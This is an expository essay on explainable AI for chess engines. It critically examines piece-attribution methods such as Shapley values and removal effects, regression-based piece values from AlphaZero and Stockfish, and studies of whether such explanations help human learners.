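Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the system will do next. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) does this for agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads an explanation of an agent, then predicts the agent's decision in a situation the explanation did not cover. The score is the share of correct predictions, so no human has to judge whether the explanation looks convincing.

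Removal effects can be tested similarly, by removing two pieces at once. If the effects fully described how the pieces contribute, we could predict the new evaluation by subtracting both effects from the original score. For example, if the original score is +200 centipawns for White and the effects of two white pieces are +150 and +100, the prediction is −50. If the engine's actual evaluation is −300, the prediction is off by 250 centipawns. This error equals the interaction between the two pieces, so it shows how far we can rely on single-removal effects when more than one piece is removed.

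The most demanding test uses a system whose workings are already known. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502. One tool was lesioning, also called ablation, which means disabling parts to see what stops working. The results looked meaningful but did not show how the processor was organised.

Maier and colleagues have since rebuilt the Atari 2600, a games console that uses a version of this chip, so that gradient-based methods also work on it. The rebuilt version's memory and screen exactly match those of a reference emulator in all 64 games they tested. They have tried gradients on the path from the joystick to the screen, but they have not yet ranked attribution methods by how well they match the known mechanism.

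Mücke and Pfahler suggest replacing the trained network with an oracle that always answers correctly, so that a network's mistakes don't affect the comparison between methods. In chess, Stockfish's old handwritten formula could serve a related purpose, although it sometimes misjudges positions. If removing a bishop lowered the score by 400 centipawns, a researcher could see exactly how much of the change came from material, mobility or king safety.

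## What does a piece's number mean?

Even when an attribution passes these tests, someone still has to turn the number into a statement about the position. Spinnato published several positions with the Shapley value of each piece and a short chess commentary, so we can separate what the values support from what the commentator already knew. All the values are on the probability scale, where 1 is a certain win for White and 0 a certain win for Black:

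| Position | White's score | Values discussed below |
|---|---|---|
| Self-blocking pawn | 0.03 | White pawn on f4 −0.16 |
| Trapped rook | 0.98 | White rook +0.56, black rook −0.32 |
| Two pinned queens | 1.00 | White queen +0.58, white bishop +0.41, black rook −0.27, black queen −0.23 |
| Mate in two | 1.00 | White queen +0.31, white rook +0.24, white pawn +0.07, white knight +0.02, black rook −0.14 |

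### A pawn White would rather not have

In the first position, discussed earlier, White's pawn on f4 blocks White's own rook. The pawn's value of −0.16 means that White does worse with the pawn than without it, on average over the partly emptied boards. The number doesn't show why, so a reader has to learn about the blocked rook from the commentary or the board.

Spinnato warns that the values are not advice on what to play. In this position, White can't clear the rook's line by getting rid of the pawn. The pawn's only move is to f5, and if Black captures it there, a black pawn will stand on f5 and block the rook instead. The method leaves the pawn's square empty, but in a real game the capturing piece nearly always takes the captured piece's place. Players do sometimes sacrifice a piece to clear a line, but whether that works depends on the moves available.

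### Why the winner's pieces look better

In the rook endgame, each side has a rook and four pawns. White's rook on b2 gets +0.56 and Black's rook on b5 only −0.32. Spinnato attributes this difference in size to the black rook's lack of mobility. The position supports this explanation, since White guards b3, b4 and d5, and the rook can move safely only to c5. If it is White's turn, pushing the b-pawn to b4 guards c5 too.

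The two values alone would not be enough to show that the rook is trapped. Shapley values have to add up to White's score minus 0.5, and neither the kings nor the right to move gets a value, so the pieces' values include whatever these contribute. Suppose each side has only a king and a rook, and White can checkmate at once because Black's king is on the edge of the board. If a lone rook scores 0.98 for its owner and the full position also scores 0.98 for White, the white rook gets +0.72 and the black rook −0.24. The gap is larger than in Spinnato's example, although neither rook is trapped.

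Spinnato's two endgames with a bishop against a knight raise the same doubt. In one, White stands better, and White's bishop gets +0.36 against −0.26 for Black's knight. In the other, from a game between Melkumyan and Gabuzyan, Black is winning, and the knight gets −0.40 against +0.27 for the bishop. The commentary gives good reasons for both results. The first bishop can switch quickly between the two sides of the board, while the second is hemmed in by its own pawns. But in all three endgames the piece with the larger value belongs to the side that is ahead, which would also happen if the advantage came from something other than that piece.

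A more direct test is to change the suspected cause. Suppose we move Black's rook from b5 to c8, where it has an open file. If White's score drops a lot, the rook's position on b5 was hurting Black badly. If the score hardly changes, White must be winning for another reason.

### Reading a pin from the values

A piece is pinned if moving it would expose its king to attack. In Spinnato's example, White has a king on g7, a queen on c7 and a bishop on f3, and Black has a king on a8, a rook on a7 and a queen on b7. White's bishop pins Black's queen along the diagonal, and Black's queen pins White's queen along the seventh rank. White wins by moving the king to h8, out of the pin. If Black's queen then takes the bishop, White's queen gives mate on c8.

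Spinnato suggests that the values could help a novice find the pin, because Black's queen ranks below Black's rook (−0.23 against −0.27) and White's bishop ranks second overall. With four pieces there are only 16 boards, so we can check this by working out each one's result under perfect play. Under Spinnato's rules for illegal boards, the white queen gets +0.58, the bishop gets +0.42, and the black queen and rook tie at −0.25. The gap of 0.04 therefore comes from how the program scored individual boards, and a novice shouldn't infer much from it. Even the tie is weak evidence of a pin, because a rook beats a bare king as surely as a queen does.

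The bishop's value is better evidence that something unusual is going on, but it understates how much White needs the bishop. Without the bishop, Black's queen is free to move and White loses, so the removal effect is about +1, more than twice the Shapley value of +0.41. The f4 pawn's Shapley value is also much smaller in magnitude than its removal effect (−0.16 against about −1). A Shapley value can therefore be much higher or much lower than the effect of removing the piece.

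The removal effect doesn't identify the pin either. A bishop could be worth +1 whether it pins a queen, guards a mating square or blocks a check. Networks that predict removal effects have the same limitation. In an opening position that Tang and colleagues analyse, Black's bishop on c6 has a higher predicted value than three of the rooks on the board. They explain that the bishop stops a white knight from reaching c7 via b5, but that explanation comes from knowing the opening. Press and Golubev make a similar complaint about engine evaluations in general.

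### The knight that hardly counts

In the mating puzzle, White has a king on e8, queen on e1, rook on c7, knight on a7 and pawn on b7, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on a8. The knight's value is only +0.02, and Spinnato suggests that a solver can ignore it. This is right as a hint about which piece to move, because the solution begins with the queen moving to b4. If Black's rook then captures the knight, White's rook gives mate on c8 without the knight having played any part.

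But Black can also take the rook on c7 with the king. White's pawn then captures the rook on a8 and promotes to a knight, giving mate. This works only because the original knight guards c6 and c8, two squares the king could otherwise escape to. The original knight is therefore part of the solution in this variation.

The value is so low because White would still win easily without the knight, only not in the same way.

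### Two engines, one position

Spinnato also compared Stockfish and Leela on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. White has given up material, but both engines prefer White:

| | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| White's score | 0.906 | 0.671 |
| White queen on f4 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| White rook on f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| White bishop on b3 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| White pawn on h6 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
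| Black queen on h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Black rook on f8 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Black rook on e7 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

Spinnato says that Leela treats the rook on f6 and the queen on h8 as equally important, while Stockfish rates the rook much higher. The values show this pattern, but each of the two pieces' values differs by only 0.05 or 0.06 between the engines. Some differences are unavoidable, since the engines' scores are 0.235 apart and each engine's piece values must add up to its score. The rook and queen account for less than half of that gap, and the rest is spread over the other pieces.

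The values also have some sampling error, because the position has 16 pieces besides the kings, too many for an exact calculation within the limit of 10,000 boards. If a piece's contribution typically varied by 0.3 from board to board, the difference between two engines' values would have an error of about 0.02. The engines' centipawn scales also differ. In the line of Leela output quoted earlier, an expected score of 0.557 appears as 33 centipawns, which the Lichess curve would convert back to only 0.53. This conversion may explain part of Leela's apparent caution. The figures are clear evidence that Stockfish rates White's chances higher, but only weak evidence that the two engines have different priorities.

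*Revisiting AlphaZero's out of this world chess to reveal "Installation Theory"*, a Lichess blog post by Kingscrusher, describes White's play in this game as building a prison for Black's queen, which neither column of the table shows. The queen can only go to g7, where the h6 pawn would take it, or capture the rook on f6, which White's queen protects. The prison depends on the rook, the h6 pawn and Black's own king and pawn together. The table spreads its effect over several pieces and gives the h6 pawn one of the smaller values, even though the queen could escape to g7 more easily without that pawn there.

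### Large values and exchanges

A side's pieces can have high removal effects because its position is bad. In a puzzle from the Lichess post about the "/piecevalue" command, White is to move and win, yet Black's pieces have very high removal effects. The developer explains that Black needs every one of them to survive. When a position is close to collapse, losing any defender brings it down, so each removal has a large effect.

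In the same puzzle, Black's pawn on h7 has a value of only half a pawn, but capturing it is part of the winning line. White gives up the queen for the piece on f8, takes the h7 pawn with check, exchanges rooks and wins Black's queen. A piece with a low value can therefore still be the target of a combination. To judge who is ahead, we still need the evaluation itself as well as the piece values.

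Removal effects are also a poor guide to exchanges, because removing a piece costs its owner something and gives nothing back. Suppose White is at +40 centipawns, White's knight has an effect of +330, and Black's knight has an effect of −310. Exchanging the knights won't leave White at −290, since Black loses a knight too. If x and y are the two knights and I is their interaction, the score without both is

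E(P without both) = E(P) − v(x) − v(y) + I(x, y)

which is 40 − 330 + 310 + I, or 20 + I. If the knights were fighting over the same squares, I could easily be larger than the 20.

Even this formula doesn't give the result of a real exchange. One player captures and the other recaptures, so both use a move and at least one piece usually ends up on a new square. An engine can play the exchange and evaluate the resulting position, which is more reliable than combining removal effects.

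### One position and the average position

Tang and colleagues distinguish a piece's relative value, which is its value in one position, from the general value of its type, which is an average over many positions. The grandmaster Jonathan Rowson calls relative value the piece's "quality". It can change within a few moves, even if the piece doesn't move. According to the Lichess post, White's pawn on e4 loses some of its value as soon as Black replies with a pawn to c5. Black's a-pawn is worth almost nothing in the starting position but considerably more after the opening moves of the Najdorf Sicilian, which include advancing it to a6.

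General values usually come from regression, a way of finding the weights that best predict one quantity from others. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at one second per move. For each position they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move had than the opponent. They then looked for weights w that predicted the result of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, through the formula

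g = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅)

Each d is the difference in the number of one type of piece, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The fitting minimised the average squared error. Dividing the weights by the pawn's weight gave the AlphaZero values listed earlier, including 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

Tomašev and colleagues caution that these values are not a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human games. They also applied the method to chess variants. In one where pawns can also move sideways, a queen is worth only 5.92 pawns and a rook 2.99. The queen moves as before, but each piece is worth fewer pawns because the pawns are stronger. A low ratio can therefore result from strong pawns as well as from a weak queen.

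Tang and colleagues found average removal effects of 3.77 pawns for a rook and 5.14 for a queen, much lower than AlphaZero's values of 5.63 and 9.5. The two calculations need not agree, partly because AlphaZero's values are regression weights, taken before the S-shaped curve flattens them. Removal effects measure the change in the output, so they already include any flattening in the evaluator. Suppose a pawn's weight is 0.2 and a queen's is 1.9. Starting from equality, an extra pawn raises the prediction by tanh(0.2) = 0.197 and an extra queen raises it by tanh(1.9) = 0.956, only 4.8 times as much, although the queen's weight is 9.5 times as large. For a rook, the ratio falls from 5.63 to 4.1.

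Regression and deletion can also give different values because players often give up a pawn on purpose in return for an attack or faster development. Suppose being a pawn down lowers a player's evaluation by 100 centipawns by itself, but in half of all such positions the player has compensation worth 80. A regression based only on piece counts would estimate an average drop of 60, whereas deleting a pawn from a balanced position lowers the evaluation by the full 100 because nothing else on the board changes. Players sacrifice pawns far more often than queens, so regression may understate the value of pawns in particular, which would raise the other pieces' values when expressed in pawns.

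### How much weight does Stockfish give material?

Researchers can also run a regression on an engine's evaluations instead of on game results. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did this for Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both its neural network and its old handwritten formula. They computed both static evaluations for 100,000 positions and fitted each with a weighted sum of piece-count differences. Both sets of piece values were close to the textbook values. The handwritten formula's values for knights, bishops, rooks and especially queens were slightly higher than the textbook's, and the network's were slightly lower.

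They then measured how much of the variation in each evaluation could be explained by the concepts in the handwritten formula, and divided the explained part among the concepts with Shapley values:

| Concept | Neural network | Handwritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (adjusts for endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Piece imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
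| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material and more on dynamic features such as passed pawns. The difference in material is partly due to the concepts explaining less of the network's evaluation. Over all 13 concepts, the handwritten formula's column adds up to 1.00 because the formula is the sum of those concepts, while the network's column adds up to only about 0.75. Material makes up nearly the same share of what the concepts explain, 55% for the network and 57% for the formula. In the article's text, the fit for the network is even lower, at under 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The network's lower piece values are more direct evidence that it gives material less weight.

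These shares also differ from removal effects because they depend on how much material varies among the sampled positions. If both sides had equal material in nearly every position, material would explain almost none of the variation, yet removing a queen would still change the evaluation greatly.

The most practical use of removal effects may be comparing a piece's value in one position with its general value. Tang and colleagues suggest telling players which pieces are performing above or below their general value. That general value should be an average from the same engine and method, because almost every queen in their data would seem to be underperforming by the textbook scale.

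### Do the numbers help anyone learn?

Spinnato hopes that piece values will connect modern engines with the way people teach chess, but reports no controlled study with learners, and nobody appears to have published one since. The SARFA experiment tested saliency maps only as hints and didn't have players solve anything afterwards without them.

The nearest study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), concerns explanations in words. The researchers taught online participants to recognise pins and forks (a fork is an attack on two pieces at once), with up to ten practice puzzles followed by five test puzzles. During practice, one group saw only the recommended move, another also saw an empty explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw a useful one, for example that a pawn was forking the king and rook. The researchers wrote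 all the explanations themselves. They conclude that most explanations make users more satisfied regardless of quality, so satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

Numbers under the pieces could easily have the same effect, because they look precise and come from a strong engine. In one respect they are also closer to the empty explanations than to the useful ones, because a student who sees +0.41 under a bishop learns that the bishop matters, but not that it is pinning the queen. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes another experiment with human players, who solved puzzles with or without a written strategy beside the board. The text stayed on the screen throughout each puzzle, so the experiment measured how useful the advice was at the time, not what players remembered.

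A fair test of piece values would need a group of students who saw plausible but wrong numbers, such as the correct values shuffled among pieces of the same colour. If students with the real values did no better on new positions than students with the shuffled ones, any benefit would come from looking at the board more carefully. A group that got one sentence of commentary instead of numbers would also help, since most of what a student could use in another game comes from the commentary in Spinnato's examples.
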